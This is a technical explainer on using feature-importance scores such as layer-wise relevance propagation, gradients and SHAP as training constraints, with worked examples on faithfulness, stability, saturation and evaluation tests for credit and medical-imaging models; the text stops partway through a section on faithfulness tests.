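# Faithfulness and stability of feature-importance scores used as training constraints

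## What it means to limit a feature's importance in training

People sometimes want a machine-learning model to make little or no use of one of its inputs, or features. A lender may not want gender to affect a credit decision, and a hospital does not want a diagnosis to depend on a tube that happens to lie across the X-ray. One family of methods tries to limit a feature's influence during training. These methods compute an importance score for how much the feature contributed to each prediction, and add a penalty to the training objective when the score is too high. One way to compute the score is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. Whether the penalty works depends heavily on the score, and researchers designed most of these scores to examine models that were already trained.

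Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its records list each past customer's features (age, job, loan amount, duration, gender) and a label, repaid or defaulted. A predictor is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an applicant's features $x$ into a number, here the estimated probability of repayment. The weights $\theta$ are the function's adjustable numbers. A training loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how far the prediction is from the true label $y$, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce the average loss over the records. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. If men in the old records repaid more often, gender helps lower the loss, and the trained model will probably use it.

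### Why deleting the feature is often not enough

Deleting the gender column prevents a model from using it directly, but other columns may carry much of the same information. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tested this on a Taiwanese dataset of 30,000 credit customers. They trained separate models to predict a customer's gender from the remaining columns and reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.65. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.65 is far too low to identify a customer's gender reliably, but a credit model can still use the information. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status, and purely financial columns such as the credit limit also carried some information about gender.

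*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lending company Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can stand in for a protected attribute. Such features can reveal a person's group individually or in combination. Deleting all of them reduces accuracy, because many are useful for legitimate reasons. In Sharma's example, the length of a credit history helps to predict repayment and also reveals age.

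Deleting a sensitive feature can even increase discrimination. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* simulates lending under different legal regimes with data from a global fintech lender, and finds substantially more discrimination under regimes that prohibit the use of gender. For machine-learning models, the increase came from changes in the training procedure, because developers engineered and selected features differently when gender was missing.

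Images usually have no column to delete. The standard medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so drains are common in the X-rays with a positive label, and a network can learn to detect the drain. The drain is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a network had a ROC-AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

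An annotator can draw a mask on an image to mark the parts that should not matter. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argue for keeping those parts and penalising the model for using them, rather than blanking them out, because annotations may be imprecise and blanking would also remove anything marked by mistake.

### Importance scores

An importance score, or attribution, is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, by a stated method. The method belongs in the definition because different methods give different numbers. Six common ones are:

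- The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a very small amount, $\partial f/\partial x_i$.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.
- Integrated gradients averages the input gradient along a straight line from a reference input (the baseline, often all zeros) to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value.
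- SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change in the output when the feature joins the others, taken over all the orders in which they could join.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them whose coefficients serve as the scores.
- Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of an image, with a neutral value and records how much the output falls.

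*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives an example of how much their scores can differ. The function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ climbs steeply from zero and then flattens out. At $x = 1$, the gradient and gradient times input are both $5e^{-5}$, about 0.034. But moving $x$ from 1 back to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, which is the score from both integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 and occlusion with 0 as the neutral value. This problem is usually called saturation. The feature has already had its effect, so a small further change in it barely changes the output.

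Integrated gradients has its own weakness because its scores depend on the choice of baseline. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each feature a score of 0.5, while a baseline of $(1, 0)$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The same model would therefore violate a rule limiting $x_1$'s score to 0.4 under the first baseline and satisfy it under the second.

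### Reliance, faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Four terms distinguish these matters, and the saturating function can illustrate all of them. If $x$ is a gender code, 1 for men and 0 for women, and the output is an approval score, then the model approves men and rejects women.

Reliance is how much the output changes when the feature changes, regardless of the feature's importance score. Here it is 0.993, close to the maximum. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is agreement between importance scores and reliance. For a male applicant, the occlusion score is faithful, but the input gradient of 0.034 is not.

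Plausibility is agreement between the scores and what people think should matter. A compliance officer who thinks gender should not matter will find the unfaithful gradient plausible and the faithful occlusion score implausible. Stability is how little a score changes when the input or the model changes slightly. The gradient is fairly stable at this point (it is 0.035 at $x = 0.99$), so a score can be stable and plausible and still be badly wrong about the model.

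Stability can also fail by itself. Adding the ripple $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to the function moves the output by at most 0.001 and hardly changes reliance, but the gradient then swings from about $+1$ to about $-1$ when $x$ moves by 0.003.

For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$ at every input. The output changes by exactly $w_i$ times any change in $x_i$, so the gradient accurately measures the model's reliance on that feature. The two can differ in neural networks because the functions they compute are highly curved.

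### The limit as an optimisation problem

An importance limit is a requirement that a feature's score stay at or below a set value $c$. Write $I_i(f_\theta, x)$ for the score of feature $i$ in the prediction for $x$. Training under the limit then means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I_i(f_\theta, x_n) \le c \;\text{ for every } n.$$

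Standard neural-network training has no direct way to enforce a side condition like this, so practitioners move it into the objective as a penalty on the breach:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n) + \lambda \, \max\big(0,\; I_i(f_\theta, x_n) - c\big) \Big].$$

The penalty is zero while the feature's importance score is within the limit, and above the limit it grows with the excess. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much exceeding the limit counts relative to the task loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. A finite $\lambda$ does not guarantee that the score stays within the limit, because exceeding it can lower the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty overwhelms the task loss, and the networks trained by Ross and colleagues did no better than guessing in that case.

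Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, define a limit of this kind for any scoring method and test it with LRP on a credit model. They rescale the scores so that the top feature in each prediction has importance 1, then divide any excess over the limit $c$ by $1 - c$. With $c = 0.1$, a score of 0.55 gives a violation of size 0.5. They also note that limiting gender alone, like deleting it, leaves the model free to use age and other correlated columns. They propose weaker penalties on those columns, in proportion to their correlation with gender.

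The same idea works for images through masks. Ross and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared input gradients of all masked features, which amounts to a limit of zero on each. They chose gradients partly for speed, because training needs new scores at every step. On a laptop, explaining one digit image took them 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with a gradient. Training also requires calculating how each weight affects the score, which is easy with gradients and awkward with sampling methods.

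### What people hope to gain

One hope is that the penalty changes which features the model uses. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. They tested this on Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising the input gradients on the squares restored test accuracy to the level reached on digits without squares. In this experiment, the penalty therefore changed the network's behaviour on new data as well as its importance scores.

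*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports similar evidence from tests on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. The penalties acted on importance scores for directions inside the network, and the image encoder was frozen. All seven versions gave worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) above 95% when the trainable part was linear and above 94% when it was nonlinear.

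People also hope to specify behaviour that the labels leave open. Ross and colleagues built tiny coloured images in which two rules separate the classes equally well: whether the four corner pixels match, and whether the three pixels at the top middle all differ. Ordinary training consistently learned the corner rule, and penalising the corners' importance made the network learn the other rule. This required annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 images when every training batch included annotated ones.

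Real data can be misleading as well as ambiguous. Ross and colleagues recall a hospital model that treated asthma as lowering the risk for pneumonia patients, because the patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor knows that this is wrong, but nobody could tell from the records alone. The approach therefore requires someone who can write this knowledge down, which Ross and colleagues concede is hard when single features, such as pixels, mean little on their own.

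### When the score becomes the target

Both hopes depend on the score remaining a good measure while training lowers it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) applies this law to this kind of training.

When an auditor computes gradients for a finished model, the weights are fixed and were chosen without regard to the gradient. A low gradient on gender is imperfect evidence, since saturation may have produced it, but nothing in training favoured that saturation. A penalty on the gradient changes this, because the optimiser moves the weights in any direction that lowers the sum of task loss and penalty. It can lower the penalty by making less use of gender, but this raises the task loss, because gender predicts the label in these records. It can also lower the penalty by using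 gender as much as before in a form that the score misses, which leaves the task loss unchanged. The more predictive the shortcut, the more strongly training favours the second option.

The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ would fail a gradient limit applied to all applicants, because its gradient is 5 at $x = 0$, the code for women. An S-shaped curve that is flat at both codes and steep halfway between them, such as $1/(1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)})$, can pass. Its gradient is about 0.0009 for both men and women, so every applicant in the data meets a limit of $c = 0.001$. Yet its outputs for men and women differ by 0.9999, and the model's decisions depend only on gender.

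Training need not end up there, and on Decoy MNIST it evidently did not. The more loosely the score is tied to reliance, the more room there is for that outcome. The Waterbirds setting with a frozen encoder and a linear final stage leaves very little room, for the same reason as any linear model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found that when the encoder could also change, importance along the background direction grew back whenever the direction used in the penalty went too long without an update.

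*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) raises a related objection about stability. Penalizing the gradient at a training point controls it only at that point, and in an ordinary network an imperceptible change to the irrelevant features can alter the gradient drastically.

Dembinsky and colleagues compared changes in importance scores with changes in model behaviour on images of clothing with artificial shortcuts. Penalties on the input gradient raised the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. The two figures are on different scales. However, using the same masks to remove the background from training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, so the penalties missed much of the possible improvement in behaviour.

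## Computing importance scores with LRP and other methods

Most of the penalties described so far acted on the input gradient. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and it is now a family of rules. Whether a model meets an importance limit can depend on which rule is used.

### Dividing the output layer by layer

Each neuron in a network adds up contributions from the layer below. Neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $a_i$ is the output (activation) of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Many neurons also add a constant, the bias. The neuron then passes the sum through an activation function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to 0.

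LRP first runs the network forward and records the activations. It then works backwards from the output. In the version that Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the winning class starts with its own prediction score as its relevance, and every other class starts with 0. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

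$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

This is the basic rule, also written LRP-0 or LRP-z. The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and the input scores add up to the prediction $f(x)$. This property, called conservation, does not determine how much of the total each input should get.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

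$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y = h_1 - h_2 .$$

At $x = (1, 0.5)$, the hidden neurons are $h_1 = 2.5$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, and the output is $y = 2$. The neurons contribute $2.5$ and $-0.5$ to $y$, and these contributions are their relevances. Neuron $h_1$ receives $2$ from $x_1$ and $0.5$ from $x_2$, so its relevance of $2.5$ is divided into those same amounts. Neuron $h_2$ receives $1$ from $x_1$ and $-0.5$ from $x_2$, which are $2$ and $-1$ times its value of $0.5$. Its relevance of $-0.5$ therefore becomes $-1$ for $x_1$ and $+0.5$ for $x_2$. Adding the relevance from both neurons gives $x_1$ a score of $2 - 1 = 1$ and $x_2$ a score of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

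### The epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules

Three common variants change the fraction in the basic rule. Below, $z_j = \sum_k z_{kj}$ and $z^+ = \max(0, z)$.

- Epsilon: $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$. The added constant prevents division by zero and damps weak or contradictory contributions. Some relevance disappears at each step.
- Gamma: $\dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k (z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^+)}$. Positive contributions count for more than negative ones.
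- Positive-only, or z-plus: $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}$. Negative contributions do not count at all.

The gamma rule equals the basic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows. Another family of rules, LRP-β, multiplies the positive shares by $1 + \beta$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the negative shares, so $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule.

Suppose an importance limit requires $x_2$ to have at most 0.6 times the importance of the top feature. In the table, the step from the output to the hidden neurons always uses the basic rule, and only the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs changes.

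| Rule on the last step | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Importance of $x_2$ | Limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | broken |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.57 | met |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | met |
| Positive-only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | met |

Every row uses the same network. The scores under the gamma and positive-only rules differ from those under the basic rule only because of $h_2$. Raising $x_2$ lowers $h_2$, which raises $y$, and the basic rule gives $x_2$ a score of 0.5 for this. The positive-only rule drops the negative contribution to $h_2$, so $x_2$ gets no score through $h_2$. The epsilon rule shrinks the fractions at both neurons, so its scores add up to 1.83 instead of 2. The gamma rule meets the limit if and only if $\gamma \geq 0.5$.

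We can check these scores by setting each input to 0 in turn. This lowers $y$ by 1 for $x_2$ and by 1.5 for $x_1$. By this measure, $x_2$ has an importance of 0.67, which is over the limit. Three of the four rules would therefore pass a model that relies on $x_2$ too much.

### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, applying the basic rule at every layer gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. The proof takes one step. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron $j$ is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it, $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. For an active ReLU neuron, $a_j$ equals the sum in the denominator of the basic rule, so the two cancel:

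$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

with the sums running over the active neurons. The assumption holds at the output, where the relevance is $f(x)$ and the gradient is 1, so it holds in every layer below. In the example, $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ near the chosen point. The gradient is $(1, 2)$, and multiplying by the inputs gives $(1, 1)$.

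Penalizing basic LRP scores in such a network is therefore the same as penalizing gradient times input. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ also gave nearly the same scores as gradient times input.

Biases complicate the result, and practitioners handle them differently. *Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend et al., 2026) treats the bias as one more contributor, so the bias keeps its share of the relevance. The cancellation then still works, but the input scores no longer add up to the prediction. Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores the total but can create very small denominators. For example, if the inputs contribute 0.01 in total and the bias adds 0.49, the activation is 0.5. A relevance of 0.5 is then divided by 0.01, which multiplies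 every contribution by 50.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) consider division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods. Their *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* divides by the number of inputs instead and has no setting to tune. It conserves total relevance only up to a factor, so anyone who sets a limit on the scores as a share of the prediction has to rescale them first.

None of these rules solves the saturation problem. Take $y = 2 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - 5x)$, where $x$ is a gender code of 1 for men and 0 for women. The output is 2 for men and 1 for women. For men, the hidden neuron is off, so no relevance passes through it. For women, the input is 0, so its contribution is 0 whatever the weight. All four rules therefore give gender a score of 0 for every applicant, although gender alone determines the output.

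### Rule settings and faithfulness

Practitioners often use different rules in different parts of a network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested a common mixture that uses the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, a rule from the LRP-β family in the convolutional layers below, and sometimes a "flat" rule, which spreads relevance evenly, near the input. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object.

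On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best mixture of rules put 40% of the relevance inside the box for objects covering at most a quarter of the image. The basic rule put 24% there, and an even spread over the image would have put 13%. The ranking of single rules depended on the setting. The positive-only rule put more relevance inside the box than the basic rule on ImageNet (31% versus 24%), but less on the PASCAL VOC photographs (16% versus 24%). The PASCAL VOC photographs often show several kinds of object, and the positive-only rule tends to highlight all of them, whichever class it is meant to explain.

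This measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a model may use the background. Kohlbrenner and colleagues partly addressed this objection by covering either the object or its surroundings. The class score consistently fell more sharply when they covered the object, so the models depended mainly on the objects.

A more direct test of faithfulness removes the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the network's output falls. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) ran this test in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks: ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T. Faithfulness worsened when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. In their transformer example, $\gamma = 10$ was too low and $\gamma = 1000$ was suitable.

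The second result comes from the denominator of the gamma rule. If a neuron's positive contributions add up to $P$ and its negative ones to $-N$, the denominator is $(1 + \gamma)P - N$. With $P = 1$, $N = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this is zero. A ReLU neuron with those contributions would output zero and have no relevance to pass on, but many transformer layers have no ReLU and can carry relevance on negative values. With $\gamma = 1000$, the denominator is zero only if the negative contributions are 1,001 times as large as the positive ones.

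Another problem with a high $\beta$ is that positive and negative relevance can both grow from layer to layer while their sum stays the same. Binder and colleagues prove that, for one unit of relevance at the output of an $n$-layer network, LRP-β scores span a range of at most $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$. With $\beta = 1$ and ten layers, this worst-case bound is 786,432, whereas the range under the positive-only rule is at most 1 at any depth.

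A setting that gives faithful scores may still give noisy ones. Binder and colleagues averaged the scores for 25 noisy copies of an image, repeated this with 25 new copies, and compared the two averages after scaling them to the same size. On EfficientNetV2-S, the difference between the averages was 1.8 times as large for the gradient as for the positive-only rule, and about five times as large for the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1000$ as for the gradient. The lifted-γ variant, which adjusts the setting automatically, was steadier than the gradient.

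Some researchers choose the settings by search. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) tuned a separate setting for each layer of the image network VGG-16 on 64 images. When they added slight noise to the input, the scores from the tuned settings changed by 0.27 on average, compared with 1.16 under the basic rule. But *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) points out that the criteria for such a search can conflict, so improving one may worsen another.

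These studies all tuned rules for networks that had already been trained. Training under an importance limit keeps changing the weights, so settings that suited the network at the start may suit it badly by the end. Retuning during training is also risky because, as the two-input example shows, a new setting can bring a model within the limit without changing the model. It is safer to fix the rule before training and evaluate the result with a measure other than LRP.

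### Adapting LRP to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use layer normalisation and attention, which the rules above do not cover. Layer normalisation rescales a token's features by their mean and variance. Attention computes each token's new content as a weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors, $O = AV$. The weights $A = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$ come from comparing one token's "query" vector with another's "key" vector. Both the normalisation and the attention weights depend on the input, which breaks conservation.

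One solution is CP-LRP, which Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. It treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics from the forward pass as constants and sends all relevance through the values, so queries and keys always get zero relevance. If a model uses a word such as "she" only to decide which other words to attend to, CP-LRP gives that use no score, and a penalty on the scores misses it.

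*AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) closes this gap. It divides the relevance of each product in $AV$ equally between the attention weight and the value, then propagates the weight's half through a linear approximation of the softmax to the queries and keys. Later projects, such as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), use these rules.

Equal division has its own drawback, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. The scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. In their example, $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, so $y = 24$. A network that computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, so the scores are $(6, 6, 12)$. A network that computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ gives $(12, 6, 6)$. The two networks always produce the same output,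 and removing any one input lowers that output by 24. Yet only the first network would satisfy a limit of 0.6 on the relative importance of $x_1$.

You et al. compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is removed, using a BERT language model trained to classify film reviews. On single sentences from the SST dataset, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. CP-LRP, which ignores the softmax, thus agreed better with leave-one-out on short texts, even though it leaves part of the computation without a score. None of these correlations is high, so the scores are a poor basis for a strict limit on single words.

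Zimmermann and colleagues also got better results in an image transformer by holding the attention weights constant. Their localisation score was 0.711, compared with 0.624 when they used the full gradient through the attention block. Earlier LRP rules also omitted word order. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules for positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, and treats each input as a pair of token and position so that position can have a score too.

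### The scores as training targets

The scores must be recomputed at every training step, so the amount of compute they take matters more than it does when explaining a single prediction. The table compares the common methods for a model with $d$ features.

| Method | Computation per example | Baseline | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input | one backward pass | none stated | none |
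| LRP | one modified backward pass | none stated | none |
| Integrated gradients | one backward pass per point on the line | required | none with fixed points |
| SHAP, exact | up to $2^d$ evaluations | required | none |
| SHAP, sampled | one evaluation per sample | required | yes |
| LIME | many evaluations, then a linear fit | replacement values | yes |
| Occlusion | one evaluation per feature | replacement value | none |

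LRP takes about as much compute as a gradient because a program can calculate it as a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for the epsilon rule by changing the derivative at certain layers, running a single backward pass and multiplying the result by the input. Penalizing either LRP scores or gradients adds another pass, since training has to differentiate through the backward pass.

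LRP scores consist of sums, products and quotients of activations and weights, so they are differentiable almost everywhere. However, small denominators can make their derivatives very large. The derivative of $1/z$ is $-1/z^2$, so a denominator of 0.01 that multiplies a score by 100 can multiply its derivative by 10,000. In ReLU networks, LRP scores, like plain gradients, can also jump when a neuron switches on or off. The derivative of the score does not reflect these jumps, so the optimiser's updates do not account for them.

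LRP software can also give the optimiser an incomplete gradient. A common shortcut, which *RelP* (2025) lists for attention, is to mark the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This produces exactly the intended score when the score is used only as an explanation. During training, however, the program also treats those weights as constants when it differentiates the penalty, so the optimiser gets no information about how changing them would affect the score, even though the score depends on them.

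Gradient times input and LRP implicitly use a baseline of zero, because a feature with the value 0 scores 0 under all the rules above except the flat rule. Recoding gender from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2 can therefore change the scores even if the model's bias is adjusted to keep every prediction the same. With integrated gradients and SHAP, the user chooses the baseline explicitly. Integrated gradients with 50 points on the line takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

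Exact SHAP is feasible when a table has only a few features. The bank in the opening example uses five, which requires 32 evaluations per applicant. Twenty features require 1,048,576, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact SHAP generally infeasible beyond that. Sampling requires fewer evaluations, and the result is still differentiable if the program keeps track of the model's output on every sampled copy. LIME scores can in principle be made differentiable in the same way, though Zhang and colleagues describe LIME's explanations as often coarse and unstable.

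Sampling noise also distorts the penalty, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the true score is 0.5, the limit is 0.6, and the estimate is either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The model meets the limit, but half of the estimates exceed it by 0.1, so the average penalty is 0.05. Training then pushes the score further down than the limit requires. Averaging more samples reduces this effect but takes proportionally more compute. The same applies to averaging gradients or LRP scores over noisy copies of an input. Binder and colleagues used 25 to 100 copies.

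Occlusion needs a separate forward pass for each feature it scores, so it is slow for an image with thousands of pixels or when the limit is relative to the most important feature. A lender who wants an absolute limit on gender alone needs only one extra forward pass per applicant, with the gender code changed. The penalty then acts directly on the change in the output, and for a single column it takes no more computation than LRP.

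## Testing whether a score reflects what the model uses

A lender can measure how much a model relies on an applicant's gender code by switching the code and seeing how much the output changes. A chest drain in an X-ray is harder to remove without altering the rest of the image, so developers who want to limit its influence usually score its importance with gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Before optimising such a score, they can test it on an ordinary trained model by removing the highest-scoring features, with or without retraining, by planting a feature with a known role, or by replacing the model's weights with random ones. Each of these tests can be wrong about whether a score reflects what the model uses, in either direction.

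### Removing features in order of score

The tester ranks the features of one input by score, replaces the top few with a neutral value such as the average colour, and records the model's output. The tester then replaces the next few, and so on until none are left. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly in this order and stay high for a long time when the lowest-scored features are replaced first. Researchers call the two output curves MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first).

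*Restricting the Flow* (2020) measures the area between the two curves. Dembinsky and colleagues use the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), which they credit to Šimić, Sabol and Veas and which gives the early steps more weight:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $w_i$ is the weight of step $i$, and $L_i$ and $M_i$ are the heights of the LeRF and MoRF curves after that step. For a set of images, the height is the share of images on which the model still predicts its original class. Suppose $n = 4$, the LeRF curve is 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and the MoRF curve is 0.5, 0, 0, 0. The gaps $L_i - M_i$ are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are 1, 0.422, 0.125 and 0.016. The DDS is $0.5 + 0.422 + 0.0625 + 0 \approx 0.98$.

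The weighting can change which score ranks higher. A second score with a LeRF curve of 1, 1, 1, 0 and a MoRF curve of 0.9, 0, 0, 0 has a larger average gap (0.525 instead of 0.5), but its DDS is only 0.65. The highest possible DDS also rises with the number of steps, from about 1.55 with four steps to 5.51 with twenty, so DDS values from different numbers of steps need rescaling before comparison.

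Removal tests check only the order of the scores, whereas an importance limit acts on their size. If a method divided all its scores by 100, both curves would stay the same. But a feature that scored 0.5 would then score 0.005 and meet a limit of 0.1, even though the model had not changed.

Removing pixels from a photograph also creates an input unlike those the network was trained on, so the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

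### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute scores for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If a score is good, replacing the pixels it ranks highest should reduce accuracy faster than replacing random pixels. Because training varies from run to run, they train five networks for each method and percentage.

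The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass) did no better than random choice. Two methods that compute scores for 15 noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR can mislead when features are redundant. If two features carry the same information, removing one does not lower a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on it entirely. A credit model that uses gender could rely on age and marital status instead when retrained without it, and its accuracy might hardly change. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR and a related test called ROAD favour blurry score maps.

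A toy example by Hooker and colleagues shows a deeper difference between what ROAR measures and what an importance limit needs. They generated data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label, while the noise $\eta$ enters all 16. Hooker and colleagues then used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly as they removed these features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

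They count this as a success for retraining, and it is one if the aim is to find features that are informative about the label. But the best linear model also gives weight to the 12 other features, because they contain $\eta$ and help subtract it from the informative ones. Retraining hid the original model's reliance on these 12 features, because a new model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. An importance limit concerns the original model's reliance, so the simpler test is more relevant here.

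### Planting features with a known role

Testers who build their own data know in advance which features a score should highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a faithful score should highlight a different object for each model. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. The test is limited because a compact object in an artificial picture may be much easier to score correctly than a natural shortcut spread across an X-ray.

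In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether a method derives its scores from the model's output instead of from the way the inputs produced that output, which they call explanatory inversion. After training, they add a feature that is a multiple of the model's own output plus some noise. The model could not have learned to use this feature, so it should receive no importance. In their image test, several of the four methods they tried (integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME) gave importance to an added bright pixel in the top-left corner.

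This test also uses unfamiliar inputs, and a model that has never seen a bright corner pixel may still respond to one. If occlusion gives the pixel a nonzero score, covering the pixel changed the output, so the score is correct. Testers should confirm that adding the feature leaves the output unchanged before concluding that the score is wrong.

Tan and colleagues combine two quantities into an inversion score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst:

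$$\text{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}} .$$

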